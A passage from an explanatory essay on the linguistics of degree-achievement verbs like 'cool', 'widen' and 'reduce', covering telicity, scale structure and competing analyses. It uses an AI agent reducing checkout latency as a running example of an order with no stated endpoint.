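# Degree achievements and missing endpoints in verbs like optimize, reduce and clean up

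## Verbs of change and the question of when they are finished

Many English verbs, such as "widen", "cool", "dry" and "reduce", describe a change in how much of some property a thing has. Linguists call them degree achievements, a name that goes back to the semanticist David Dowty's work in 1979. Linguists have studied these verbs so much because they specify the direction of a change but often leave open how much change is enough. For example, "the road widened" is true whether the road became one metre wider or ten.

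A missing endpoint is usually no problem for a listener who only wants to know what happened, but it is harder for someone who has to carry out an order. Suppose an online shop measures its checkout latency, the wait between a customer's request and the server's response, and finds that the slowest 5% of requests take at least 480 milliseconds. An engineer tells an AI agent to "reduce checkout latency." An agent is a language model working in a loop, in which it acts through tools, sees the results and acts again. Its runtime is the software that runs the loop and decides whether another turn follows. The agent rewrites a database query, and the figure drops to 479 ms. It is unclear from the order whether the work is now done, would be done at 300 ms, or is never done because a lower figure is always imaginable.

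### Telic and atelic descriptions

A description of an event is telic if it sets an endpoint at which the event is complete, and atelic if it doesn't. The linguist Howard Garey coined "telic" in 1957 from the Greek *telos*, meaning "goal". *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) gives the examples "He was swimming in the lake", which is atelic, and "He was swimming across the lake", which is telic because the far shore is the endpoint. The verb is the same in both, so the endpoint must come from the phrase as a whole. A direct object can also supply an endpoint, since playing chess has no built-in end but playing a game of chess does.

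Telicity is therefore a property of descriptions and not of events, as the semanticist Manfred Krifka has stressed. A single afternoon of work on the shop's servers could be described as both "the agent worked on latency" and "the agent brought latency down to 300 ms", but only the second description includes an endpoint.

Krifka also defined the distinction mathematically. He calls a description *quantized* if it never applies to both an event and a proper part of that event. He calls it *cumulative* if, whenever it applies to two events, it also applies to their sum. Two stretches of running add up to running, so "run" is cumulative and atelic. No proper part of eating two apples is itself an eating of two apples, so "eat two apples" is quantized and telic. However, Filip (2021) points out in *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)* that "drive to Boston" and "darken" can be telic without being quantized,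 since the second half of a drive to Boston is also a drive to Boston, and the second half of a darkening is also a darkening. The definition in terms of an endpoint is therefore safer to use.

The older classification that most of this work builds on comes from the philosopher Zeno Vendler, who in 1957 sorted verbs by the way they relate to time. Leaving aside states such as knowing or loving, he had three classes:

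- **Activities**, such as pushing a cart, go on for a while and have no set end. Any part of the pushing is of the same nature as the whole.
- **Accomplishments**, such as drawing a circle, also take time but, in Vendler's words, "proceed toward a terminus which is logically necessary to their being what they are". If Sam needed ten minutes to draw a circle, he had not drawn it after five.
- **Achievements**, such as reaching a summit, happen at a single moment.

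Vendler presented these as classes of verbs, but his examples of accomplishments were all longer phrases. Filip treats that as a sign that the classes apply to phrases too.

### Three tests

Speakers rarely have firm intuitions about whether a phrase "has an endpoint", so linguists rely on tests. The best-known test compares "in an hour" with "for an hour". "Sam drew a circle in ten minutes" is fine, but "Sam drew a circle for ten minutes" is odd unless Sam worked on it without finishing. The judgements reverse for "pushed the cart". An "in" phrase measures the time from the start of an event to its endpoint, so it sounds odd when there is no endpoint. A "for" phrase measures out part of an activity that has no endpoint of its own, much as "five pounds of" measures out a quantity of apples. It sounds wrong with a description that already includes an endpoint, just as "five pounds of" sounds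 wrong with "a boy".

Kearns (2005) warns in *Telic Senses of Deadjectival Verbs* that the test can mislead because "in an hour" can also mean "after an hour". "The price increased in a month" most naturally means that the price went up after a month had passed, which leaves open how long the increase took. She therefore checks whether the process filled the whole period. If Sam drew a circle in ten minutes, he was drawing it throughout the ten minutes, but if he reached the summit in an hour, he was not reaching it throughout the hour.

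Another test is whether the progressive "is V-ing" entails "has V-ed". If Sue is singing, she has already sung, but if John is recovering, he has not necessarily recovered and may never do so. An atelic description is true of an event almost as soon as the event begins, whereas a telic one becomes true only when the event reaches its endpoint.

The remaining test adds "almost". "Sam almost drew a circle" can mean either that he considered drawing one but never started, or that he drew most of it and left a gap. "Sam almost pushed the cart" can only mean that he never started. The second reading requires both a process and an endpoint that the process falls short of. "Sam almost reached the summit" lacks this reading because reaching has no middle at which to break off. The test therefore singles out accomplishments, not telic descriptions in general. This is typical of the tests, which, according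 to Filip, pick out overlapping clusters of phrases and do not converge on Vendler's classes.

### What happens with cool, lengthen and straighten

The table applies the tests to three degree achievements, on the readings that come most easily when nobody has supplied further context.

| Test | cool | lengthen | straighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in an hour" | "The soup cooled in an hour" is fine | "They lengthened the rope in an hour" is odd without a target length | "They straightened the rope in an hour" is fine |
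| "for an hour" | Fine | Fine | Possible, if the rope may still be bent |
| "is V-ing" entails "has V-ed" | Yes if it means "cooler", no if it means "cool" | Yes | No |
| "almost V-ed" | Two readings | One reading: they never started | Two readings |

"Lengthen" looks like an activity verb, "straighten" like an accomplishment verb, and "cool" like both. But "lengthen" can also behave like an accomplishment verb, depending on the sentence. *Telicity Corresponds to Degree of Change*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, contrasts dripping water that lengthened an icicle for an hour with a tailor who lengthened a pair of trousers in an hour. Trousers, unlike icicles, have a proper length, so knowledge of the world can supply an endpoint that the verb lacks.

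Verbs that switch between telic and atelic were already known. People eat rice for an hour but eat a bowl of rice in an hour, because the object changes from an unlimited quantity to a limited one. "The soup cooled", however, can be telic or atelic with no change in wording. That is awkward for any scheme that assigns each verb, or even each sentence, to one class. Other verbs also allow both readings (one can wash a car in thirty minutes or for thirty minutes), but with verbs like "cool" the ambiguity is part of their everyday use.

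### Why "degree achievement" is a poor name

Dowty broke verbs down into a few abstract predicates. One of these was BECOME, where "BECOME φ" is true of a stretch of time if φ is false at its start and true at its end. On his analysis, achievements contain BECOME, while accomplishments also contain CAUSE, which means that one event brings about another. According to Van Valin's *Achievements and Accomplishments*, Vendler separated the two classes by whether the event is instantaneous, whereas Dowty also separated them by causation.

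Dowty's achievements could therefore last any length of time. Melting, freezing, drying and growing all counted, because each is a change of state and the verb doesn't include a cause. The "degree" in the name refers to the kind of change. According to McNally (2017), in *On the scalar properties and telicity of degree achievements*, Dowty counted a verb as a degree achievement if it entails a change in a vague, gradable property, and his class included "sink" and "improve" as well as "cool" and "widen".

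In Vendler's classification, an achievement is over in an instant, like spotting a friend in a crowd, but soup does not cool in an instant. Civardi and Bertinetto find "achievement" confusing for these verbs and prefer a different label. Kearns keeps the name but separates three senses of these verbs, only one of which it fits. "The soup cooled" can report a single step from warmer to cooler, where the result only has to be cooler than before, and this is an achievement in Vendler's sense. It can also report a series of such steps with no set end, which is a process (Vendler's activity), or a process that runs until the soup counts as cool, which is an accomplishment. When linguists argue over whether a degree achievement is telic, they nearly always have the process and accomplishment senses in mind.

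These senses match the three answers to the latency question well. If any drop counts, the agent has finished at 479 ms. If the order describes an open-ended process, the work is not complete at any figure. The answer "300 ms" makes sense only if something has fixed 300 as the level that counts as low. Pier Marco Bertinetto and Mario Squartini made a serious case in 1995 for treating even the smallest step as an endpoint. They argued that such verbs are always telic because they always entail some new state, even if only that of being cooler than before. Kearns accepts that this is a kind of endpoint but distinguishes it from the one in the usual telic reading. The distinction seems right, since hardly anyone waiting for soup to cool would consider it done after a tenth of a degree.

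Some later writers use Dowty's term for a smaller class of verbs. McNally restricts her study to verbs formed from adjectives, such as "darken" and "cool", and leaves out "improve". Smith and Yu, in *Decomposing Degree Achievements*, narrow the term further, to verbs built on adjectives with open scales, such as "wide". Both definitions would exclude "reduce" and "optimize", which contain no English adjective. Dowty's original criterion depends on what a verb means rather than how it is formed, so a verb for lowering a quantity has a good claim to belong.

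### Open and closed scales

Since about 1999, most explanations of these verbs have started from scales, which are sets of degrees ordered from lower to higher. Scales, such as those of length, temperature and dryness, differ in which endpoints they include. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish four types and write them as intervals between 0 and 1: (0,1) includes neither endpoint, [0,1) only the lowest, (0,1] only the highest, and [0,1] both. For a verb of change, the important end is the one the change is heading towards, so a scale is called closed here if it has a highest degree of the property and open if it doesn't.

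The usual test for whether an adjective's scale has an endpoint is to add "completely". A towel can be completely dry, a tub completely empty and a rope completely straight, because dryness, emptiness and straightness each have a maximum. "?Completely long" and "?completely wide" sound strange because there is no maximum length or width. The test also works for verbs of motion, where the scale is a path. One can enter a house completely, but hardly approach it completely.

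Scale type explains much of the table. Speakers take "straighten", "flatten" and "empty", which have closed scales, as telic by default, while "lengthen", "widen" and "rise" have open scales and are atelic by default. Verbs in either group can also have the other reading, as the example of the tailor's trousers shows.

Latency has a lower limit, since no response can take less than zero milliseconds. But "?completely low latency" sounds as odd as "?completely long", and no engineer would take the order to the agent as a demand for zero latency. A numerical limit is evidently not enough to give a word a highest degree that speakers treat as its endpoint.

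"Cool" fits the pattern least well. Things can nearly always get colder, and Filip lists the verb among those with open scales. Yet "the soup cooled in ten minutes" is ordinary English, and recipes tell people to let a cake cool completely. Cooks take that to mean room temperature, though they know the cake could get colder.

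## How a scale gives a verb its endpoint

The link between closed scales and telic verbs needs an explanation, because a scale is a set of ordered degrees and an endpoint is a moment in an event. In *Scale structure underlies telicity in "degree achievements"* (1999), Hay, Kennedy and Levin explain it by treating these verbs as hidden comparisons. "The icicle lengthened" compares the icicle with itself at an earlier time, much as "this icicle is longer than that one" compares two icicles. Both sentences can include an amount, as in "the icicle lengthened three centimetres" and "this icicle is three centimetres longer than that one."

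### The difference value

On this account, "lengthen" relates an object, an event and an amount *d*, which Hay, Kennedy and Levin call the difference value. The verb applies when

> length at the start of the event + *d* = length at the end of the event

The same equation works for the other verbs when "length" is replaced with the relevant property. It also covers verbs for decreases, because a decrease in one property is an increase in its opposite. For example, a rope that shortens by two metres increases in shortness by two metres.

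The equation does not specify an endpoint. The rest of the sentence, or the situation, can supply one by fixing the amount *d*. If nothing fixes *d*, the sentence means only that the equation holds for some *d* greater than zero. "The icicle lengthened" is then true as soon as the icicle has grown at all, and it stays true however long the growth continues, so the description is atelic. If something fixes *d*, the description becomes true only when the change has reached that amount, so it is telic. *On the semantic structure of deadjectival verbs* (Schindler 2024) summarizes the proposal as the claim that telicity depends on whether the difference value is bounded.

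A measure phrase such as "5 inches" sets the endpoint most plainly. If a rope measures 20 inches and someone lengthens it 5 inches, the event is complete at 25. The usual tests for an endpoint support this. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that a crew can be widening a road five metres without having widened it five metres, and that "the lake cooled four degrees" goes with "in two days" but hardly with "for two days".

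"Completely" fixes *d* indirectly by naming the scale's maximum, so *d* is the difference between the starting degree and that maximum. Two ropes may need very different amounts of straightening, but for both, "straightened completely" describes an event that ends when the rope is straight. "Halfway" also names a point, so a curtain can fall halfway in ten seconds, but neither adverb suits an open scale.

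"Significantly" gives the description an endpoint without specifying an exact amount or a maximum. To lengthen a ten-metre rope significantly, one has to add at least the minimum that counts as significant for such a rope, perhaps a metre. It may be impossible to say exactly where that threshold lies, but adding a centimetre falls short of it, and the description becomes true only once the rope has reached it.

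"Slightly" also restricts *d*, but it sets a maximum amount of change and no minimum. Someone who is straightening a rope slightly has therefore already straightened it slightly, which shows that the description is atelic. The term "bounded" can mislead here because a maximum is also a bound in the ordinary sense. An endpoint requires a minimum above zero, an amount of change that must occur before the description is true.

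The "for" test gives an awkward result for "slightly". If "straightened the rope slightly" is atelic, it should accept "for ten minutes", but "they straightened the rope slightly for ten minutes" sounds wrong. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use a solution from Zucchi and White's work on a similar puzzle about phrases like "a quantity of milk". "The soup cooled a bit" means that there is some small amount by which the soup cooled. On this solution, "there is some small amount" applies to the whole sentence from outside the verb phrase. Inside the verb phrase, the amount already has a definite value, though it is unnamed. "For ten minutes" combines with the verb phrase, so it clashes with that definite amount just as it would with "four degrees". This makes the theory consistent with the example, but the "for" test no longer shows directly whether such sentences are telic.

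Speakers can withdraw an endpoint that comes from the scale alone without contradicting themselves, but not one that comes from a word such as "completely". "I straightened the rope, but not completely" is fine, while "They straightened the rope completely, but it isn't completely straight" is a contradiction. Hay, Kennedy and Levin concluded that without "completely" the endpoint is an implicature, an inference that listeners draw because they expect speakers to be informative. They allowed that knowledge of the situation can supply an endpoint in the same way, as with the tailor's trousers.

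### Measuring from the starting degree

Kennedy and Levin (2008), in *Measure of Change*, kept the comparison but changed how the amount enters the meaning. In their account, a gradable adjective such as "wide" contributes a measure function, which takes an object and a time and returns a degree, such as a canyon's width at that time. "The canyon is wide" is true only if that width reaches a standard, which the function doesn't supply and no audible word in English introduces. In "the canyon is 2 km wide", the measure phrase "2 km" takes the place of the standard.

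As Schindler explains the analysis, the comparative "taller than Nick" uses the scale of height with everything below Nick's height cut away. Nick's height becomes the bottom of the new scale, and anyone no taller than Nick sits there. "Ten centimetres taller than Nick" means ten centimetres above that point.

A degree achievement cuts the scale in the same way, but at a different place. For "widen", the new scale starts at the object's width when the event began. The verb's measure of change function takes an object and an event and returns the object's position on this shortened scale at the end of the event. An object that hasn't changed is at the bottom of the scale, the zero point, and so is one that has become narrower, because the scale contains nothing lower. The result depends only on the first and last moments of the event, so if the shop's latency falls from 480 ms to 300 ms and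 then climbs back to 470 ms, the measure of change for the whole event is 10 ms.

The zero point explains why "The canyon widened 30 kilometres" means that the canyon became 30 km wider, not that it became 30 km wide. In *The composition of incremental change* (2012), Kennedy treats this as evidence that "widen" doesn't contain the ordinary meaning of the adjective "wide". If "widen" meant "become wide", then "widen 30 kilometres" ought to mean "become 30 kilometres wide".

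Other degree expressions support the comparison. One can warm the soup ten degrees, less than the coffee, as much as someone else did, or so much that nobody can eat it. Each of these expressions has a counterpart with "warmer" and restricts the difference between two degrees. In "she warmed the soup too much", "too much" applies to the change in temperature.

When there is no measure phrase, the verb needs a standard just as the bare adjective does. This gives Kennedy and Levin's condition for when the verb applies:

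> measure of change of *x* over the event ≥ standard for the verb

The standard here belongs to the verb's shortened scale, not the adjective's full one, so it applies to how much something has changed rather than how wide or dry it is.

### Two readings from one condition

Whether a degree achievement is telic depends on where the standard lies. The verb's scale always has a minimum, even when the adjective's scale has none, because it begins at the object's starting degree. For example, width has no lowest degree above zero, but the lowest degree of change for "widen" is no change. If the standard is set at this minimum, any increase is enough, and the object reaches a comparative endstate, with more of the property than before. This reading is atelic because the description becomes true almost at once and applies to parts of the event as well as to the whole.

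If the minimum standard is zero and the condition requires a change of "at least" zero, a canyon that stays the same width counts as having widened. McNally avoids this by setting the standard at the smallest positive change. She also quotes a version in which Kennedy and Levin require the change to exceed the standard, but that wouldn't work for a maximum standard, since nothing can exceed a maximum. The condition is best read as requiring some change above zero for a minimum standard and a change all the way to the top for a maximum one.

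A maximum standard is available only if the adjective's scale has a maximum, because cutting off the lower part of a scale doesn't change its upper end. Dryness has a highest degree, so "the shirt dried" can mean that the shirt changed as much as it could and ended up completely dry, which is the maximal endstate. Leal (2010), reviewing Kennedy and Levin's paper, explains that this reading is telic because the shirt does not have the maximum degree in any earlier part of the event. "Widen" cannot have this reading, since width has no highest degree.

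Kennedy's examples fit this account. With a minimum standard, "The shirt dried on the line for a few minutes" is acceptable even if a shower then soaked it again, and a sink can empty for 15 seconds before someone closes the drain. "The canyon is widening, but it hasn't widened" is a contradiction, as expected if any widening at all is enough.

Schindler accepts this analysis but objects to the common description of telic verbs as meaning "become A" and atelic verbs as meaning "become more A". The verb "dirty" doesn't fit that description. The scale of dirtiness has a minimum, perfect cleanliness, but no maximum, and anything above the minimum counts as dirty. If children are dirtying a clean floor, it meets the standard for "dirty" from the first footprint, but there is no point at which the dirtying is complete. Schindler concludes that bringing about the standard endstate and having an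 endpoint are separate properties that need separate explanations. She seems right, and in practice this means that knowing an adjective now applies to a result doesn't by itself show that the process leading to it is over.

### Why "widen" does not mean "become wide"

"The gap widened" doesn't normally mean that the gap became wide. A gap that grows from two millimetres to three has widened, though it is still narrow. This still needs explaining, because every context in which people call a gap wide contains a standard for "wide". It is not obvious why "widen" can't use that standard as its endpoint, which would make it telic.

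Kennedy and Levin's answer is a principle called Interpretive Economy, which Kennedy had proposed for adjectives in 2007. It requires listeners to work out what would make a sentence true from the conventional meanings of its words as far as they can, and to turn to context for a standard only when those meanings don't provide one.

For adjectives, the principle explains the contrast between relative and absolute standards described in Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005). "Tall" has a relative standard. In Schindler's example, someone 165 cm tall doesn't usually count as tall among adults but does among ten-year-olds. The scale of height has no endpoint that could serve as the standard, so the standard depends on the comparison group. "Full" and "visible" have absolute standards. A glass is full at the maximum, and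 a spot is visible if it can be seen at all, whatever the comparison group. The scales for both adjectives have endpoints, which speakers know as part of knowing the words.

Applied to verbs, the principle implies that a verb can depend less on context than the adjective inside it. The scale for "wide" has no fixed point, so what counts as wide depends on context. The scale for "widen" always has one, because it begins at the starting width. Listeners therefore understand "widen" to mean that a gap got wider by some amount, and they don't need to ask how wide it must be to count as wide.

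Kennedy and Levin allow exceptions. An intermediate degree can serve as the standard if it has become part of a verb's conventional meaning, as they argue has happened with "cool". McNally, following Kearns, doubts that this can cover every case in which a verb has an endpoint short of the maximum.

However, Interpretive Economy permits readings based on either end of a closed scale, since both the minimum and the maximum belong to the conventional meaning of a word like "dry". Yet people who hear "the shirt dried" assume that the shirt is dry. Kennedy notes that a speaker can say "the shirt dried, but it didn't become dry", though the listener then has to go back and reinterpret the first half.

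Kennedy's reason is that the telic reading is stronger, since it entails the atelic one and contains more information. A shirt that became completely dry also became drier, but a shirt can become drier and still be wet. He appeals to something like the Strongest Meaning Hypothesis, a 1998 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that listeners choose the strongest meaning compatible with the context. A phrase like "for a few minutes" is incompatible with the telic reading, so listeners choose the atelic one. "Widen" has only one reading, so there is no choice to make.

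Negation is a problem for this explanation, at least if "strongest" applies to whole sentences. The strongest reading of "The shirt didn't dry" is that the shirt became no drier at all, but people readily say it of a shirt that has gone from soaking to damp. So the preference for the maximum seems either to apply to the verb phrase before negation is added, or to depend on habit as well as informativeness.

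### "Reduce", "reduce by" and "reduce to"

The theory gives exact results for the shop whose checkout latency starts at 480 ms. Kennedy applies the same kind of analysis to "raise" and "descend", and it extends easily to "reduce". The scale for "reduce" is one of lowness and begins at the starting figure, here 480 ms. The measure of change is the starting figure minus the final one.

The standard for the bare description "reduce checkout latency" is the minimum, so any change above zero is enough. At 479 ms, the measure of change is 1 ms and the description is true. Speakers don't treat zero milliseconds as a maximum, so the description has no second reading on which reducing latency means eliminating it.

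"Reduce checkout latency by 30%" replaces the standard with an amount. Thirty per cent of 480 is 144, so the endpoint lies at 480 − 144 = 336 ms. "Reduce checkout latency to under 200 ms" instead names a final state, and the required change follows by subtraction: more than 280 ms. Both phrases pick out a place on the verb's scale. A "by" phrase does so by distance from the bottom, and a "to" phrase by giving the figure itself. Changing the starting figure separates them:

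| Description | Endpoint from 480 ms | Endpoint from 600 ms | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reduce latency" | None: true at any lower figure | None: true at any lower figure | Some change |
| "reduce latency by 30%" | 336 ms | 420 ms | The size of the change, as a share of the start |
| "reduce latency to under 200 ms" | First figure below 200 ms | First figure below 200 ms | The final state |

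With a "by" phrase, the endpoint depends on the starting figure, so both the person using the phrase and anyone checking the result need to know that figure. A "to" phrase can be checked from the final figure alone, except that the figure must also have come down. Cutting 480 ms by 30% leaves 336 ms, but cutting it to 30% of the original figure leaves 144 ms.

The amount in a "by" phrase can also be read as either a minimum or an exact figure. On Kennedy and Levin's definitions, a change only has to be at least as large as the stated amount, so a fall from 480 ms to 300 ms, which is 37.5%, would count as a reduction by 30%. Kennedy adds that a measure phrase normally turns "at least" into "exactly", and then only the part of the fall from 480 ms to 336 ms fits the description. The endpoint is 336 ms on both readings.

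### Eating plums and widening canyons

Endpoints can also come from sources other than scales of width and dryness. "Eat rice" is atelic and "eat a plum" is telic, though neither seems to involve the degree of a property. Manfred Krifka explained this contrast by the way eating uses up its object, in work from 1989 and 1992 that also gave his definitions of quantized and cumulative descriptions. Each part of the eating corresponds to a part of the food, and vice versa, so when half the plum is gone, half the eating is over.

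Because of this correspondence, the whole verb phrase can take on properties of the noun. "Eat a plum" is quantized because half a plum is not a plum, and "eat rice" is cumulative because rice added to rice is still rice. Likewise, "drink a glass of beer" and "write a poem" are quantized, while "drink beer" and "write poetry" are cumulative.

The correspondence fails for "widen". The whole canyon is there throughout and its width increases bit by bit, rather than one part of the canyon being used up after another. "The canyon" refers to a single, definite object, just as "the plum" does, yet "the canyon widened in a million years" is odd while "Kim ate the plum in a minute" is fine. Gillian Ramchand raised this problem in 1997 and added further correspondences, so that verbs of motion unfold along a path and degree achievements along a property scale. Kennedy objects that three separate rules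 miss what the verbs have in common, which is that something changes by degrees along some dimension.

The simplest way to unify them would be to put a scale inside every verb. The 2002 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare do this by treating "Kim ate two bowls of rice" as an increase of two bowls in how much rice was eaten. By 2012 Kennedy had given up the idea, partly because degree expressions don't attach to "write" or "eat" as they do to "warm". One can warm the soup too much, but "Jones wrote the paper too much" is strange. The natural wording is "Jones wrote too much of the paper", where the expression of amount is part of the object.

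He also draws on Malka Rappaport Hovav's evidence that verbs like "scrub" only name a kind of activity. "Cinderella scrubbed all night" is fine without an object, but "we cooled all night" needs one. "Scrub" can also take a scale of results from another word, as in "she scrubbed the table clean" or "she scrubbed her knees sore." "They cooled the room empty" is impossible, presumably because "cool" already has its own scale.

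Kennedy therefore takes the scale from the noun. The meaning of "dumplings" includes a way of measuring by counting units, and this count can become a measure of change, just as the measure function for width can. "Kim ate ten dumplings" is true of an eating in which the quantity of dumplings changes by ten, and is telic. "Kim ate dumplings" only requires a change greater than zero and is atelic. The two sentences differ in the same way as "widened 30 kilometres" and "widened".

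A phrase for a particular thing, such as "the plum", contains no count that could change. Kennedy proposes that it contains an unspoken "part of", which measures how much of the thing the event has affected, from none of it to all of it. This scale has a maximum, so, as before, there are two readings. The event can affect all of the plum, which is the stronger reading and the default, or only part of it. His example is a large eel called Mr Unagi, whom one can eat in 30 seconds flat, or eat for a few minutes before switching to tofu. Whibley applies the same division between verb and object to watching a movie, which ends when the viewer has seen the entire movie. This stretches the idea, since watching a movie doesn't change the movie.

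The object's quantity matters for "eat" but not for "widen" because the two verbs get their scales from different sources. In both cases the endpoint depends on a standard for how much change is enough. With "eat", the object supplies the scale on which that change is measured, so "ten dumplings" and "dumplings" set different standards. With "widen", the adjective "wide" supplies the scale, and the object contributes only its starting degree. Kennedy leaves open how to make nouns supply a scale of change only where they should. "Push ten carts" doesn't describe a change in the number of carts, but a rule that turned every count into a measure of change would wrongly predict that it does.

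Orders can combine the two kinds of verb phrase. "Write ten tests" has an endpoint that "write tests" lacks, and the number alone supplies it. In "reduce the latency of ten pages", the number sets how many pages the agent has to work on, but the verb still requires only some reduction for each page, so cutting one millisecond from each would make the description true.

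## Where context puts the endpoint when the scale has none

A tailor who is halfway through lengthening a pair of trousers has not yet lengthened them, but traffic that is lengthening a commute has already lengthened it. Hay, Kennedy and Levin used this contrast in 1999 to show that the same verb can have an endpoint with one object and lack it with another. The scale of length is open in both cases, but trousers have a proper length that serves as the endpoint, while a commute has none.

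They drew a similar contrast with "cool". "The soup cooled in ten minutes" is natural because everybody knows that soup on a table ends up at room temperature. A lake has no familiar target temperature, so "the lake cooled" normally means only that the water got colder. Schindler thinks that "cool" usually has this second meaning. For example, one can say that the air has cooled after rain when it is still 25 °C. In a large corpus of American English, she found that all but one of the entries for "cooled completely" were about food. Linguists have discussed cooling soup since the 1960s, and she suspects that the example has misled them about how often such verbs have an endpoint.

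### What the speaker can take back

Hay, Kennedy and Levin treat these contextual endpoints as implicatures, as they do the endpoint of "straighten the rope". A speaker can therefore withdraw them, unlike an endpoint stated in words such as "two inches". Both "The tailor lengthened my trousers, but not completely" and "The soup has cooled, but only slightly" are acceptable.

Kearns finds this explanation weak for the soup. With a closed scale, the listener adds "completely", which has a definite meaning. For the soup, Hay, Kennedy and Levin say the listener assumes that it cooled to some definite degree, because that is more informative. But cooling always stops at some degree, so the assumption adds nothing unless the context picks out a particular one. Their account doesn't explain why context can do this for cooling soup but apparently not for a widening gap.

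She also doubts that the tailor is evidence about scales. Lengthening trousers follows a familiar sequence of steps, which Kearns calls an action script: the tailor unpicks the hem, pins it at the new length and sews it again. Halfway through the job, the trousers are not halfway to their new length. Shortening them involves nearly the same steps, although it goes the other way along the scale. And if trousers had a maximum length, a finished pair ought to be "completely long", which nobody says. Because an action script could always supply the endpoint when there is an agent, Kearns bases her own argument on sentences without one, such as "the sky darkened".

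This is a fair objection to the example, but it only changes the source of the tailor's endpoint from what people know about trousers to what they know about tailoring.

### Does the sky have to be completely dark?

Kearns's main argument is about closed scales, where Hay, Kennedy and Levin's theory ought to work best. If the endpoint comes from the top of the scale, then a completed darkening should leave the sky in the maximal endstate, as dark as it can be. Kearns argues that it only has to reach the standard endstate, in which the sky counts as dark:

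1. Darkness has a maximum. "The sky is completely dark, but it could be darker" is a contradiction, so "completely dark" must name the highest degree.
2. "The sky darkened in an hour" has a telic reading, on which the sky was getting darker throughout the hour and the darkening was then complete.
3. On this reading, a speaker can add "but it wasn't completely dark". The darkening was therefore complete before the sky reached the maximum.
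4. On the same reading, a speaker cannot add "but it wasn't dark".
5. The endpoint is therefore the moment at which the sky begins to count as dark.

She finds the same pattern with "quieten" and "ripen". Fruit can ripen in five days without being completely ripe, but not without being ripe.

A tank that has emptied normally has nothing left in it. Kearns argues that this apparent counterexample fits both theories, because the adjective "empty" already refers to the maximum, so becoming empty is the same as becoming as empty as possible. If one bag is emptier than another, the other bag isn't empty, whereas a room can be quieter than a library that is also quiet. "Dry" is a little looser, since people call clothes dry when they are slightly damp but ready for ironing, though they don't call paint dry while it is tacky.

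"Cool" has no maximum, and "the soup is completely cool now, but it could be cooler" is not a contradiction. Kearns takes "completely" here to mean something like "definitely". The level that counts as cool also varies with the purpose. "The soup cooled in ten minutes" can mean that it became too cool to eat, if people want it hot, or cool enough to eat, if it was too hot before. In both situations the cooling is complete when "the soup is cool" becomes true. On this account, context only has to set a standard for "cool", which it must do for the adjective anyway, and doesn't need to give temperature a special upper limit.

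Kearns also points out a problem with the idea that the endpoint comes from an unspoken "completely" that speakers can withdraw. If it did, adding either "for an hour" or "but not completely" should remove the endpoint. Adding "for an hour" to "the sky darkened" does make it atelic, but "the clothes dried in an hour, but not completely" still describes a drying that took an hour and came to an end.

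A closed scale also doesn't predict how easily a verb loses its endpoint. "Darken", "dry", "empty" and "close" all have closed scales, but "the sky darkened for an hour" is fine, "the paint dried for an hour" is slightly odd, "the tank emptied for an hour" is worse, and "the door closed for a few seconds" hardly works as a description of a door in motion. Kearns relates these differences to how strictly people use the adjectives. A room can be dark without being completely dark, and a tank can be "pretty empty", but a door can't be "fairly shut". These are one linguist's judgements, and she offers them only as a ranking, but the pattern is hard to explain if only the maximum matters.

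### Three readings and their endstates

The disagreement is easier to follow with Kearns's three senses separated by the state in which each one ends. "The room quietened" can have any of these readings:

| Reading | What happened | Endstate |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The room became quieter and quieter for a while | Comparative, reached again at every step |
| Achievement | The room became quieter in a single step | Comparative, reached once |
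| Accomplishment | The room became quieter until it was quiet | Standard |

A room that has just become quieter can become quieter again, but a room that has become quiet can't become quiet again unless the noise returns first, as long as the standard for "quiet" stays the same. Kearns therefore defines accomplishments more by this uniqueness than by how long the change takes. If a room stays noisy for a few minutes and then suddenly falls quiet, she counts that as an accomplishment. This stretches Vendler's term, since his accomplishments take time, but it emphasizes the feature that matters for deciding when a change is over.

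"Increase" and "decrease" have only the comparative endstate. After a price increase, the price is higher than before, but it need not have reached any particular level. Kearns classes "the price increased in a month" as an achievement, because the month is only the time that passes before a single increase. "The price increased for a month" describes a series of increases, which makes it a process.

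Even a single step leaves a result. "The pressure increased for a few minutes" can mean that the pressure rose and then stayed higher for a few minutes, whereas "John walked for a few minutes" has no such reading. Likewise, "the price has increased" is a normal way to report news, but "John has walked" is strange. Bertinetto and Squartini counted this result as an endpoint. But any increase produces it at once, and every further increase produces it again, so it gives no reason to stop at one level rather than another.

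Like Hay, Kennedy and Levin, Kearns thinks that "become more A" is the basic meaning of every such verb and that listeners add the endpoint as an implicature. The position of "quickly" supports her. "The tank quickly emptied" clashes with "but we blocked the leak before it was half-empty", whereas "the tank emptied quickly" allows that continuation. Even "empty", which strongly favours an endpoint, can thus describe a process that never reached it. Kearns differs from Hay, Kennedy and Levin in thinking that the listener adds "and became empty", or "and became cool", rather than "completely".

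### Kennedy and Levin's reply

In 2008, Kennedy and Levin answered the sky example by arguing that people use "the sky" loosely, and can say that it darkened when most of it did. "It wasn't completely dark" would then mean that some patches were still light, and the parts that had darkened could still have reached the maximum. As evidence, they gave sentences that rule out this loose use and that they judged unacceptable, such as "All of the sky darkened in an hour, but it wasn't completely dark" and "The sky darkened in an hour, but no part of it was completely dark".

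McNally disagrees and finds both sentences acceptable if "completely dark" refers to the depth of the darkness rather than how much of the sky it covers. This seems right, because at dusk the whole sky can turn an even, deep blue that is dark without being black.

Schindler sides with Kennedy and Levin and suggests another test, the sentence "The sky darkened in an hour, but it wasn't really dark", which she finds unacceptable. The test doesn't favour either side, because "it wasn't really dark" can simply mean that the sky wasn't dark, and Kearns's theory also predicts a contradiction in that case. Schindler is also unsure how "really" works with such adjectives.

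A German example from Jens Fleischhauer is harder to explain away. A speaker can say that a condition has stabilized (*sich stabilisiert*) but is not completely stable, and cannot say that it has stabilized but is not stable. Unlike the sky, a condition doesn't have patches, so the speaker can't mean that only part of it is stable. Schindler accepts this and appeals to a different kind of imprecision, in which people call something stable if it is close enough to total stability. This keeps the maximum as the endpoint in theory, but in practice anyone who wants to know whether the condition has stabilized must know how close is close enough, and that threshold is hard to distinguish from Kearns's standard.

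### Gelatin, pencils and babies

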